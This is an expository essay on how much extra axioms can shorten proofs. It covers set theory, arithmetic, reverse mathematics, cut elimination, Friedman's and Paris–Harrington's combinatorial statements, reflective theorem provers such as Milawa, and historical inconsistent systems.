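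GB thus proves Con(ZF, n) with on the order of (log n)² symbols, while ZF needs at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0, so the saving is already exponential. The same comparison shows that no consistent theory containing Q, with axioms a machine can recognise efficiently, proves its own consistency even on a definable initial segment. If it did, its proofs of its own finite consistency statements would be shorter than the lower bound allows. This doesn't conflict with GB's short proofs, because GB proves the consistency of ZF on the segment, not its own.

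A further step replaces doubling with exponentiation, as in the proofs in IΔ₀ + Ω₁ that particular towers of twos exist. Let J(x) say that 2ˣ has K. J is another definable initial segment, and whenever x has J, 2ˣ has I. We can then repeat the construction with J in place of I. Six rounds are enough to reach 2^65,536.

Each round gains one exponential. Pudlak notes that a segment can be made to contain the product of any two of its numbers, but that in general no such method makes it contain 2ˣ for each of its numbers x. To reach 2ₙ, a tower of n twos, GB therefore needs about n rounds. With the same rewriting of formulas as before, the whole proof stays polynomial in n. Pudlak's theorem of 1986 compares the two theories:

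- GB proves Con(ZF, 2ₙ) in a number of symbols polynomial in n. A more careful count gives on the order of n².
- Every ZF-proof of Con(ZF, 2ₙ) has at least (2ₙ)^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0 and large n.

Some sentences about sets that GB proves in m symbols therefore need ZF-proofs whose length is a tower of twos of height about √m. Solovay proved in 1990 that ZF can prove every sentence about sets that GB proves in m symbols with a proof no longer than a tower of twos whose height is a constant times √m. Ignoring the constants, a sentence with a GB-proof of 10,000 symbols may need a ZF-proof as long as a tower of about 100 twos, but never a longer one.

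### Adding sets to arithmetic

The theory ACA₀ extends PA in a similar way. It has variables for sets of numbers, and every formula that quantifies only over numbers defines a set. Its induction axiom applies to sets. It proves the same sentences of arithmetic as PA. The argument for GB also works here, with truth sets in place of truth classes, and again gives a speed-up by a tower of exponentials. Pakhomov and Daoud credit Pudlák with both this result and the one for GB.

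*ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc* (Solovay 2002) quotes a simple example that Friedman gave in a mailing-list discussion. Let A(n) be the sentence "IΣₙ is consistent", where IΣₙ is a part of PA with limited induction. IΣₙ cannot prove its own consistency, so any PA-proof of A(n) must use an induction axiom with more than n alternating blocks of quantifiers. Writing that axiom takes more than n symbols, so PA needs at least n bits to prove A(n). PA therefore needs at least 2ⁿ bits to prove A(2ⁿ), while ACA₀ proves it in at most a small constant times n bits.

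Repeated shortening extends the example to towers. ACA₀ proves A(2ₙ) in a number of symbols polynomial in n, while PA needs more than 2ₙ symbols. This lower bound comes directly from the size of a single axiom.

### The cost of removing lemmas

Towers of exponentials also appear in pure logic, when we remove the lemmas from a proof. Gentzen's sequent calculus has a rule for using lemmas, called the cut rule. If some assumptions imply A, and the same assumptions together with A imply B, the rule lets us conclude that the assumptions imply B. (This is unrelated to the definable initial segments that logicians also call cuts.) Gentzen proved that every theorem of first-order logic has a proof without cuts. In such a proof, every formula is part of the theorem, apart from changes to the terms.

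Pudlak shows how much longer these proofs can be with an example that uses an unknown property P. A few axioms describe addition and powers of two, and two more concern P:

- P(0)
- P(x) → P(x + 1)

Let Eₙ be the expression formed by starting with 0 and applying "2 to the power of" n times. The values of E₁, ..., E₅ are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The theorem to prove is that the axioms imply P(Eₙ).

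With cuts, we can treat P as we treated I. The statements that K and J are closed under the right operations serve as lemmas, and the length of the proof is polynomial in n. A proof without cuts can use the axioms only through particular instances, such as P(7) → P(8). It must include the instance P(i) → P(i + 1) for every i below the value of Eₙ. If the instance for some i were missing, P could hold of the numbers from 0 to i and of no others. All the instances in the proof would then be true, but P(Eₙ) would be false. The proof without cuts needs 65,536 of these instances for n = 5 and 2^65,536 for n = 6.

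V. P. Orevkov also found a sequence of proofs with this kind of gap. In *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts*, Baaz and Gamsakhurdia (2026) use it to show that a much smaller change, allowing cut-free proofs to move quantifiers in and out of compound formulas, can also shorten them non-elementarily.

The gap is at most a tower of twos. If a proof has m symbols and its formulas have depth at most d, removing the cuts gives a proof no larger than a tower with m at the top and height proportional to d. Pudlak also shows that the shortest proof of a short sentence has depth at most on the order of √m, so the tower's height is at most on the order of √m, as in Solovay's bound for GB.

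One proof that GB is conservative over ZF shows why the bounds agree. GB has finitely many axioms, so a GB-proof of φ amounts to a proof in pure logic that these axioms imply φ. After we remove the cuts, the proof no longer contains lemmas about arbitrary classes. Every class in it comes from an explicit use of the axioms, so we can replace each class with a formula that defines it and get a ZF-proof of φ. One lemma in the original proof could establish that every truth class leads to a larger one, but the ZF-proof must contain, in full, the formulas for each truth definition it uses.

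### Extensions that save little

Removing cuts is only one way to turn a proof in S into a proof in T. If we can translate an S-proof line by line, keeping its lemmas, the T-proof may be only polynomially longer.

An example comes from reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms are needed to prove mathematical theorems. Its usual base theory, RCA₀, has variables for numbers and for sets of numbers. Its axioms guarantee the existence of sets whose membership a computer program can decide, and allow induction on Σ₁ properties. WKL₀ adds weak König's lemma, the statement that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. The path may be uncomputable even when the tree is computable. WKL₀ proves the Heine–Borel covering theorem and much else that RCA₀ does not. But Leo Harrington showed that WKL₀ proves no new sentences of the form "for every set X, φ(X)", where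 φ quantifies only over numbers.

Harrington's proof adds paths to a system that satisfies RCA₀ until the result satisfies WKL₀. In 1996, Jeremy Avigad turned this argument into a translation of proofs. An infinite tree gives partial information about a path not yet chosen. For each formula φ, RCA₀ can express that a tree forces φ, which roughly means that φ will hold for any sufficiently typical path through the tree. RCA₀ proves that every tree forces the axioms of WKL₀, and that the rules of logic lead from forced statements only to forced statements. We can therefore replace each line of a WKL₀-proof with the statement that every tree forces it. If the proof's conclusion is a sentence of Harrington's kind, RCA₀ can then recover it from the last line. The new proof is only polynomially longer.

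The truth theory CT⁻ shows how much the speed-up can depend on a single axiom. CT⁻ adds to PA a truth predicate for arithmetical sentences, with axioms such as "'A and B' is true exactly when A is true and B is true", but no induction axioms for formulas that contain the predicate. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło gave a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any CT⁻-proof of an arithmetical sentence into a PA-proof.

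CT⁻ has a truth predicate for all arithmetical sentences, but it shortens proofs far less than ACA₀ does with partial truth sets. To copy the argument for ACA₀ in CT⁻, let I(x) say that every sentence with a PA-proof of at most x lines is true. To show that I(x) always implies I(x + 1), we need to prove that all the axioms of PA are true. CT⁻ proves separately that each induction axiom is true, but it can't prove the single statement that they all are. If we add that statement as an axiom, the theory is still conservative over PA, but I now defines an initial segment on which PA is consistent, and the speed-up over PA becomes non-elementary.

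Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović, in *On Mathematical Instrumentalism* (2005), compared IΣ₁ with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), formulated as a system of equations between primitive recursive functions. IΣ₁ proves no new equations, but it shortens some proofs by a tower of exponentials. Several theories from reverse mathematics, including WKL₀, have at most polynomial speed-up over IΣ₁. Someone who accepts only PRA can therefore shorten some proofs greatly by using induction for Σ₁ properties, but gains very little more by adding the infinite sets of WKL₀.

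### Ramsey's theorem over a weak theory

Ramsey's theorem for pairs says that if we colour every pair of numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. Leszek Kołodziejczyk, Tin Lok Wong and Keita Yokoyama showed that how much the theorem shortens proofs depends on the base theory. Over RCA₀, it gives at most polynomial speed-up on sentences whose only set quantifiers are an initial "for every set" and which have at most three alternating blocks of number quantifiers, starting with "for every". Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ^0_3-consequences of RT^2_2*, extended this result to sentences with one more block, after adding to RCA₀ a principle equivalent to the infinite pigeonhole principle. An earlier proof of conservativity had given only exponential bounds.

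However, Ramsey's theorem gives non-elementary speed-up over RCA₀*, even for Σ₁ sentences. This theory has weaker induction than RCA₀ but keeps the axiom that 2ˣ always exists.

The explanation again involves a definable initial segment, this time made up of "safe" numbers. A number k is safe if every unbounded set has a subset with k members. RCA₀* allows an unbounded set to have no subset with b members, for some number b, so not every number has to be safe. RCA₀* proves that the product of two safe numbers is safe, but in general it proves nothing stronger.

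Ramsey's theorem implies that 2ᵏ is safe whenever k is. Suppose k is safe but 2^(k/2) is not, so that some unbounded set A has no subset with 2^(k/2) members. A classical theorem gives a colouring of the pairs from 2^(k/2) points in which no k points have all their pairs the same colour. We copy this colouring onto A by matching A's members, in increasing order, with the points. By Ramsey's theorem, A has an unbounded subset whose pairs all have the same colour. Because k is safe, this subset contains k members, which contradicts the choice of colouring. So 2^(k/2) is safe, and so is its square, 2ᵏ.

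*The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* (Kołodziejczyk and Sun, 2026) describes how this leads to shorter proofs. If 2ₖ is safe, RCA₀* can prove that a tower of 2ₖ twos exists. That tower is large enough for RCA₀* to check that a weak arithmetic, with induction for bounded formulas and the axiom that 2ˣ exists, has no cut-free proof of a contradiction with 2ₖ symbols. By the tower bound for removing cuts, the weak arithmetic then has no proof of a contradiction with k symbols, even with cuts. When Ramsey's theorem holds, the numbers k for which 2ₖ is safe form a definable initial segment, and repeatedly shortening this segment gives the non-elementary speed-up.

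Weaker relatives of Ramsey's theorem shorten proofs less. Under the chain-antichain principle, every partial order on the numbers has an unbounded set in which either every two members are comparable or no two are. By Robert Dilworth's theorem, a partial order on only k(k − 1) points contains such a set of size k. So the argument used for Ramsey's theorem shows only that products of safe numbers are safe, which RCA₀* already proves. Kowalik used a forcing translation to show that the principle gives at most polynomial speed-up over RCA₀*.

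Kołodziejczyk and Sun settled the question for the two halves into which logicians usually divide Ramsey's theorem. A colouring is stable on a set if, for each member of the set, its pairs with later members eventually all have the same colour.

- The cohesive half says that every colouring is stable on some unbounded set. Kołodziejczyk and Sun show with a random colouring that it makes 2ᵏ safe whenever k is, so it gives non-elementary speed-up.
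- The stable half is Ramsey's theorem for stable colourings. It makes k^(log k) safe whenever k is, but it does not make 2ᵏ safe, and its speed-up is at most polynomial.

These results also show that some implications need stronger induction. RCA₀ proves that the chain-antichain principle implies the cohesive half, but RCA₀* can't, because the principle does not make 2ᵏ safe.

### Between a polynomial and a tower

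Presburger arithmetic doesn't fit either extreme, since the speed-up of induction over the division axioms is between double and triple exponential. Pakhomov and Daoud also compare two lists of axioms for real closed fields, the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. Both lists start with the axioms for ordered fields. One adds an axiom that every positive number has a square root and, for each odd degree, an axiom that every polynomial of that degree has a root. The other, based on Tarski's axioms for geometry, adds that every non-empty set defined by a formula has a least upper bound if it has an upper bound.

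Their test sentences imply that 2 has a y-th root for every whole number y from 2 up to 2^(2ⁿ). A formula of length polynomial in n can express x^y = z for all these y. The least upper bound axioms give a short proof, which takes the least upper bound of the numbers x > 1 with x^y ≤ 2. Proofs from the other list need axioms for polynomials of very high degree, and these axioms are long because the language has no notation for powers. The least upper bound axioms therefore have at least a double-exponential speed-up over the other list. Pakhomov and Daoud conjecture that a tower of some fixed height bounds the length of proofs from the other list.

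### Beyond a tower

A conservative extension can also shorten proofs by far more than a tower of exponentials. For example, we can extend Robinson arithmetic (Q) with variables for sets and axioms under which every formula defines a set, even if it quantifies over sets. This extension is conservative because any model of Q also satisfies the new axioms when the set variables range over all subsets of the model.

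Full induction holds for the numbers that belong to every set that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. The extension can therefore carry out all of second-order arithmetic (Z₂) on these numbers. It proves nothing new about numbers in general because it does not prove that every number is one of these.

Pakhomov (2026), in *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π^1_1-conservative over WKL_0*, explains why the speed-up exceeds every function that Z₂ proves total. If Z₂ proves that a program halts on every input, then the extension has a fairly short proof that the program halts on any particular input. A Q-proof of the same fact must be as long as the computation, up to a primitive recursive adjustment.

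Pakhomov's main result concerns a reflection scheme whose speed-up is unknown. Unlike the reflection axioms Pr(φ) → φ, this scheme does not refer to proofs. It adapts a theorem of Lévy and Richard Montague about set theory, which says that each formula has the same truth value in some level of the universe of sets as in the whole universe. In Pakhomov's version, for each formula φ, every set of numbers belongs to a countable family of sets, coded by a single set, such that φ is true of members of the family exactly when it is true of them with its set quantifiers restricted to the family.

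Adding this scheme to WKL₀ gives no new theorems of the form "for every set X, φ(X)", where φ quantifies only over numbers. Pakhomov, working with Anthropic's language model Fable 5, proved this by extending a countable model through uncountably many stages. The proof does not provide a translation like Avigad's, but it gives some information about proof length. If a theory U proves that S is conservative over T, then U also proves that some function taking each S-proof to a corresponding T-proof is total, and this function bounds the speed-up. Pakhomov shows that, for this conservation result, U can be PRA plus the axiom that every Σ₁ theorem of Z₂ is true.

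The resulting bound is far larger than a tower, but the actual speed-up may be much smaller. Logicians first proved the conservation theorem for WKL₀ using infinite models too, and Avigad found a polynomial translation later. Pakhomov leaves open whether even a primitive recursive function bounds the speed-up of the new scheme.

The table lists the main comparisons. All but the two with fixed exponential bounds involve extensions that are conservative, at least for the sentences shown.

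| Theory with shorter proofs | Compared with | Sentences | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | ZF | About sets | Tower of height about √m, for a GB-proof of m symbols |
| ACA₀ | PA | Arithmetical | Tower of exponentials |
| IΣ₁ | PRA | Equations | Tower of exponentials |
| CT⁻ | PA | Arithmetical | At most polynomial |
| WKL₀ | RCA₀ | "For every set X, φ(X)", φ arithmetical | At most polynomial |
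| RCA₀ + Ramsey's theorem for pairs | RCA₀ | "For every set", then up to three blocks of number quantifiers | At most polynomial |
| RCA₀* + Ramsey's theorem for pairs, or its cohesive half | RCA₀* | Simple arithmetical | Non-elementary |
| RCA₀* + chain-antichain principle, or the stable half of Ramsey's theorem | RCA₀* | "For every set", then up to three blocks of number quantifiers | At most polynomial |
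| Presburger arithmetic with induction | Presburger arithmetic with division axioms | All | Between double and triple exponential |
| Real closed fields with least upper bounds | Real closed fields with roots of polynomials | All | At least double exponential |
| Q with full second-order logic | Q | First-order | Exceeds every function provably total in Z₂ |
| WKL₀ + Pakhomov's scheme | WKL₀ | "For every set X, φ(X)", φ arithmetical | Unknown |

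## Are the proofs that people want shortened too?

The proofs shortened in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem are of artificial disjunctions, and those in Pudlak's are of statements about proofs. Mathematicians rarely want to prove either kind of statement. But some theorems about trees and colourings have only enormously long proofs in one theory and short ones in another.

### Sequences of trees

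Harvey Friedman found an example in a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960, which states that in every infinite sequence of finite rooted trees, some tree embeds in a later one. In a rooted tree, every vertex except the root has exactly one parent. One tree embeds in another if we can map its vertices to vertices of the other so that every edge becomes a downward path and the paths from a vertex to its children leave along different branches.

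Friedman's finite form limits the size of the trees:

For every c, there is a number n such that in any sequence of trees T₁, ..., Tₙ where each Tₖ has at most k + c vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

For c = 1, the smallest such n is 3, because the longest sequence without an embedding is a tree with two vertices followed by a tree with one. For c = 2, it is 6. One sequence of five trees without an embedding is a chain of three vertices, a root with three children, a root with two, a root with one, and a root alone. For c = 3, it exceeds 844 trillion.

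Let K be the sentence that such an n exists for c = 10. K is a Σ₁ sentence, since a machine could test any n by checking all the sequences. PA can therefore prove K by carrying out the test for a large enough n. But Friedman showed that every PA-proof of K has at least 2₁₀₀₀ symbols, where 2₁₀₀₀ is a tower of 1,000 twos.

Second-order arithmetic has a short proof, which never estimates n:

1. Suppose no n works for c = 10. Then there are arbitrarily long sequences within the size limits that contain no embedding. There are only finitely many trees of each size, so some infinite sequence contains no embedding either.
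2. Among all infinite sequences without an embedding, choose one whose first tree is as small as possible, then whose second tree is as small as possible given the first, and so on.
3. Remove the root of each tree, which leaves a finite list of smaller trees. Every infinite sequence of these smaller trees contains an embedding, since otherwise we could use it to build a sequence that step 2 would have preferred.
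4. By a lemma of Graham Higman, the same then holds for the finite lists. So the list from one tree embeds in the list from a later tree. Putting the roots back gives an embedding between the original trees, which is a contradiction.

Step 2 compares infinite sequences of trees, and PA's language has no variables for these.

The lower bound on the length of PA proofs comes from the size of n. If PA proves a Σ₁ sentence, some number satisfies the condition in the sentence, and the length of the proof gives an upper bound on the smallest such number. This upper bound grows extremely fast with the length of the proof, but the smallest n for K exceeds it for every proof with fewer than 2₁₀₀₀ symbols.

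In *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, Freund (2016) cites a bound of the same size for proofs of a Σ₁ sentence from this line of research in a theory much stronger than PA.

### Colourings with a large uniform set

The Paris–Harrington statement is that for all k, m and n, there is an N such that every colouring of the n-element subsets of {0, ..., N − 1} with k colours has a large homogeneous set with at least m elements. A set of numbers is homogeneous if all its n-element subsets have the same colour, and large if it has at least as many elements as its smallest member. For example, {3, 7, 20} is large and {4, 7, 20} is not.

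PA does not prove that N exists for all k, m and n. For any particular values, the claim is a true Σ₁ sentence, so even Robinson arithmetic (Q) proves it. Freund therefore asks how long the proofs of these instances are in the theories IΣⱼ, the parts of PA with limited induction.

With IΣₙ₋₁, the usual mathematical argument gives short proofs. Freund shows that with one level less, IΣₙ₋₂, every proof has size at least F(n − 3) for large n, where F is the extremely fast-growing function from the slow consistency statement. In the sentences being proved, the homogeneous set must have n + 1 elements, and the number of colours is a function of n bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height. With IΣₙ₋₃, eight colours are enough for every n, and the bound is F(n − 4). Freund measures proofs by their code numbers, but the result holds for any reasonable coding, and for large n the bound also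 applies to the number of symbols.

A simpler version, with n colours and a fixed level j, shows how reflection gives such a bound:

1. PA proves that every Σ₁ theorem of IΣⱼ is true.
2. PA therefore proves that whenever p is an IΣⱼ-proof of the sentence for n, a suitable N exists. So some function that PA proves total computes a suitable N from p and n.
3. The smallest suitable N grows faster than every function that PA proves total.
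4. The proofs must therefore grow faster than every such function as well.

To let the level rise with n, Freund uses a modified notion of proof in which complex induction axioms make a proof drastically longer.

Freund argues that the bound also rules out a natural way of proving these sentences in IΣₙ₋₂. If a single intelligible idea produced the proofs for all n, elementary reasoning should be able to show that it works. But elementary reasoning cannot prove that a function growing this fast always has a value.

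The bound holds only for sufficiently large n, and Freund concedes that the first such n may be too large to matter in practice. Friedman's bound does not have this limitation, because it concerns a specific sentence and a specific number of symbols.

### Reflection helps here, but consistency does not

PA has induction at every level, so it has much shorter proofs of the Paris–Harrington sentences than IΣₙ₋₂. But for large n and eight colours, a PA-proof still needs about n symbols. A much shorter proof would be too short to contain an induction axiom above level n − 3, and by Freund's bound, a proof without such an axiom must be gigantic.

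If n is a tower of t twos, PA therefore needs about 2ₜ symbols. Uniform reflection for Σ₁ sentences shortens this to the order of log t. A single PA proof shows that, for all k, m and n, PA proves the corresponding sentence. The reflection axiom then gives the full Paris–Harrington statement, and we only have to substitute a short description of the tower for n.

Con(PA) gives no such saving. Suppose PA + Con(PA) proves that N exists for some particular n. PA then proves "PA is inconsistent, or N exists" with a proof of about the same length. This disjunction is also a Σ₁ sentence, so the length of its proof limits the size of the smallest number that makes it true. Since PA is consistent, that number must be a suitable N. The lower bound on proof length is therefore almost the same for PA + Con(PA) as for PA. The same argument applies to K and to any other true axiom of the form "every number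 passes this mechanical test".

Consistency statements thus shorten proofs of statements that say a search finds nothing, such as Con(PA, n). They don't help to prove that an enormous number exists. Proving that requires reflection for Σ₁ sentences or a theory with sets.

### Do proof checkers need reflection?

The question arises in practice with software for checking proofs. HOL, an interactive theorem prover, accepts a theorem only if a program has built it from eight primitive rules. Users can write programs that take larger steps, but these programs must still carry out every primitive inference. Critics considered this too slow and proposed reflection as a remedy.

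Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, distinguishes two kinds of reflection. Logical reflection adds axioms such as Pr(φ) → φ, which make a theory stronger. Computational reflection uses faster programs. We first prove that a program D accepts only provable sentences, then run D on φ. If D accepts φ, we conclude Pr(φ), and then infer φ by the reflection rule, which adds no theorems to a sound theory.

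For example, Stanisław Leśniewski showed that a formula built only from variables and "if and only if" is provable exactly when every variable occurs an even number of times. A program can therefore check whether such a formula is provable by counting how often each variable occurs, instead of constructing a derivation.

Harrison doubted that provers needed computational reflection. Much of the work in finding a proof is search, which doesn't require formal inference. A program may examine millions of formulas before it finds a contradiction, but the derivation of that contradiction is usually short. In other cases, the slowdown from primitive inference seemed tolerable. As a hard case, Harrison implemented binary decision diagrams, a method for testing formulas of propositional logic, within HOL's rules. They ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation.

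Harrison accepted that some theorems have no feasible proof, but knew of none that a user of HOL was likely to need. If one turned up, adding a single axiom for it might be reasonable. Adding a general reflection principle would produce another theory with its own infeasible theorems, and Harrison saw no reason to expect those to matter less.

HOL can carry out the short proof of Friedman's sentence K because its logic has variables for sets and functions, so K is not a counterexample. Users of strong systems such as HOL already have the axioms that shorten the known combinatorial examples. Harrison also acknowledged that people had formalised only a tiny part of mathematics by 1995, so the lack of examples was weak evidence.

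### Milawa

The theorem prover Milawa depends on computational reflection. Jared Davis built it for a dissertation in 2009, and Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe how it works. Milawa starts with a simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs written out in the primitive rules of its logic. A user who wants to replace the current checker with a new one, N, must first give the current checker a proof of this statement:

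for every x, if N accepts x, then there is a Level 1 proof with the same conclusion as x

The command "switch" then installs N, which checks all later proofs.

Level 2 adds 26 rules of propositional logic. One of them regroups the parts of an "or" statement in one step instead of the eight needed at Level 1. Later levels add larger steps, and Level 11 can apply a whole sequence of proof-finding methods as one step. Davis originally hoped to verify these methods with Level 1 proofs, but the proofs became too large. The Level 1 proof needed to install Level 2 was manageable, though it and its supporting theorems take up 1.7 gigabytes. Each new level then made the next one easier to verify.

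Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one theorem about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. They had the software construct a proof of this theorem at each level. The table gives the proof sizes in conses, the ordered pairs from which the programming language Lisp builds its data.

| Level | Main addition | Size (million conses) | Time to build (seconds) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
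| 1 | Primitive rules | Attempt failed | – | – |
| 2 | Propositional rules | 8,289 | 6,238 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 2,879 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,279 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 2,157 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core of case splitting | 426 | 1,482 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 768 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Recorded rewriting steps | 171 | 691 | 1,430 |
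| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 167 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 65 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 8 | 163 |

The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between Levels 2 and 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller, and checking it became about 190 times faster. The saving varies by theorem because a level helps only with proofs that use its new rules.

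A factor of 300 is tiny compared with the savings in Parikh's theorem, but it made the project feasible. It doesn't refute Harrison's argument about HOL, however. Davis and Myreen expect proofs in HOL's richer logic to be much shorter than Level 1 proofs. HOL can also discard intermediate steps as it goes, whereas Milawa has to store the whole proof.

### A verified shortcut is not a new axiom

Level 1 of Milawa could prove everything the higher levels prove, given enough time and memory. Moore points out in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the Level 1 proof, because Davis proved that it exists and the trusted checker verified Davis's argument.

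A person who doubts a new axiom such as Con(PA) cannot always get a longer proof without it, because some theorems of PA + Con(PA) have no proof in PA. Con(PA) is a new mathematical claim that has to be accepted, whereas accepting a Milawa checker requires only confidence in the system that verified it.

When Milawa switches checkers, it relies on a theorem of its own logic that certain proofs exist, so the switch is safe only if that theorem is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Davis and Myreen therefore used a different prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core program follows that logic. They also verified the machine code that runs the program. These results show that Milawa never accepts a false statement, whichever checkers its users install, assuming that HOL4 is reliable and that the hardware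 and a small amount of unverified code work as expected.

### The shortest proof and the proof someone found

The table gives the sizes of the proofs that Milawa's software happened to build. There may be a much shorter Level 1 proof of the same theorem that the software would never find. Speed-up theorems compare the shortest proofs in two systems, so measurements like these cannot establish a speed-up. Friedman's lower bound for K, by contrast, covers every possible PA-proof.

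A known proof can be far longer than necessary. In November 2026, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and the company's model Claude rewrote a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions use only the three standard axioms of the proof language Lean.

A new axiom can also help someone find a proof without making the shortest proof much shorter. Suppose a prover finds a million-symbol proof in T, and a 10,000-symbol proof after adding an axiom. T may also have an 11,000-symbol proof that the search missed.

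## What if the stronger theory is false or inconsistent?

If a theory T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true of the natural numbers, then T + Con(T) is also sound. Since 0 = 1 is false, T does not prove it, so Con(T) is true. All the axioms of T + Con(T) are therefore true, and so is everything that follows from them logically. The same argument shows that we can add the consistency statement of T + Con(T), and so on, without losing soundness. Adding the reflection axioms Pr(φ) → φ also preserves soundness, because they are true whenever T proves only truths.

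If T is merely consistent, Con(T) is still true, but T may have a false theorem that contradicts it.

### When Con(T) leads to a contradiction

Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent and has speed-up over PA by every computable function. T proves its own inconsistency, because it proves that PA has a proof of 0 = 1 and that every PA-proof is also a T-proof. T + Con(T) therefore proves both Con(T) and ¬Con(T), so it is inconsistent.

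T + Con(T) is inconsistent exactly when T proves ¬Con(T). If T is consistent, ¬Con(T) is a false Σ₁ sentence, so a theory whose Σ₁ theorems are all true can add Con(T) without becoming inconsistent. Because a consistent T may still prove ¬Con(T), *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* separately assumes that T + Con(T) is consistent when it states that T can prove each finite consistency statement for T + Con(T) by brute force.

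PA + ¬Con(PA) proves many other false statements, such as these:

- PA proves 2 + 2 = 5.
- A program that searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 eventually halts.
- A certain polynomial equation, which has no whole-number solution, has one.

As with Caesar's axiom in Q, these errors never show up in calculations with particular numbers. All the theory's theorems of the form "every number passes this mechanical test" are also true, because it is consistent.

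### Frege and Church

Logicians have also adopted inconsistent theories in good faith. Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic. Frege's starting point, the second-order logic of 1879, was consistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic* explains, Frege later added an axiom, Basic Law V, in the belief that it was a law of logic. For concepts, it amounts to this:

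The extension of F is the extension of G exactly when the same objects fall under F and G.

The extension of a concept is roughly the set of objects that fall under it, and the extension is itself an object. The law seems only to give the meaning of "extension", but Frege acknowledged in 1893 that it was the one axiom others might dispute.

In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. Let R be the concept "is the extension of a concept under which it does not fall", and let r be the extension of R. If r does not fall under R, then it meets the definition of R, so it falls under R. If r falls under R, then r is the extension of some concept under which it does not fall. By Basic Law V, the same objects fall under that concept and R, so r does not fall under R either.

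The contradiction had gone unnoticed for nine years. Russell's letter arrived while Frege's second volume was in press, and Frege hurriedly wrote an appendix, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege (1848—1925)*. The appendix weakened Basic Law V, but Cook's *Diagonalization, the Liar Paradox, and the Inconsistency of the Formal System* shows that the weaker version still allows a form of the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). A later repair replaces the law with the principle that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off. This principle is enough to derive arithmetic, and it is consistent if second-order arithmetic is.

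Alonzo Church tried to avoid the paradoxes by changing the logic. *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (Church 1932) adds logical axioms to a theory of functions in which any function can take any object as input, including itself. Russell's argument assumes that r either falls under R or does not, so it fails in this system, where some statements are neither true nor false. Church did not know whether the system was consistent and proposed to test this empirically by working out its consequences.

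According to Seldin (2008), in *The Logic of Curry and Church*, Church found a contradiction very soon after writing the paper and published revised axioms in 1933. In late 1934 two of his students, Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, used a version of Richard's paradox to show that the revised system was inconsistent too. Roughly, the system can list the functions on whole numbers that it can define. Let g(n) be 1 more than the value of the nth function at n. The system can define g too, so g is the kth function on the list for some k. Then g(k) = g(k) + 1, which is a contradiction.

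Haskell Curry's *The inconsistency of certain formal logics* gives a much simpler argument that applies to many systems of this kind. For any sentence Q, self-application produces a sentence X equivalent to "if X, then Q". Suppose X. Then "if X, then Q" also holds, so Q follows. This proves "if X, then Q", which is equivalent to X, so X holds, and therefore Q. The argument does not use negation, so restricting the law that every statement is true or false does not block it.

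Church, Kleene and Rosser dropped the logical axioms and kept the theory of functions. This is the pure λ-calculus, which Church proved consistent in 1935 and then used to show that some mathematical problems have no algorithm. In 1940 Church added logic back, but with types that prevent a function from taking itself as input.

### Two versions of the Burali-Forti paradox

The next two contradictions come from the ordinals, which measure the lengths of well-orderings. A well-ordering is an ordering in which every non-empty collection has a first member. The ordinals are well-ordered, so if they form a set, some ordinal Ω measures their length. But the ordinals below Ω, which are a proper initial part of all the ordinals, also have length Ω. This is impossible, because a well-ordering never has the same length as a proper initial part of itself. This contradiction is the Burali-Forti paradox,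 and Church had left open whether it arose in his 1932 system.

W. V. Quine's set theory New Foundations (1937) seemed to avoid the paradox. In this theory, a formula defines a set only if we can number its variables so that, wherever "x is a member of y" occurs, y's number is one higher than x's. The formulas "x is not a member of x" and "the ordinals below α have length α" both fail this test. In New Foundations, we therefore cannot prove the second formula for every α by considering the smallest α for which it fails.

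In *Mathematical Logic* (1940), Quine extended New Foundations with classes, much as Gödel–Bernays class theory extends ZF. Every formula defined a class of sets, so ordinary induction was available for every formula. A class was a set if its formula passed the numbering test, even if the formula quantified over all classes. The extra classes did not obviously add new sets, and the numbering test still blocked Russell's paradox.

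Rosser derived the Burali-Forti paradox from this system in 1942. The ordinals formed a set, even when the definition of well-ordering quantified over all classes. The exceptions to "the ordinals below α have length α" now formed a class, so if there were any, there had to be a first one. In 1950 Hao Wang repaired the system by requiring formulas that define sets to quantify only over sets. He proved that the repaired system is consistent if New Foundations is. Randall Holmes later proved New Foundations consistent, and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked version of the proof in 2024.

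In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a constructive theory in which every object has a type and the type of all types is itself a type. This was simpler than having a separate type for each level. He argued that every computation in the theory ends, which would imply that the theory is consistent, but his argument relied on the same assumption about the type of all types.

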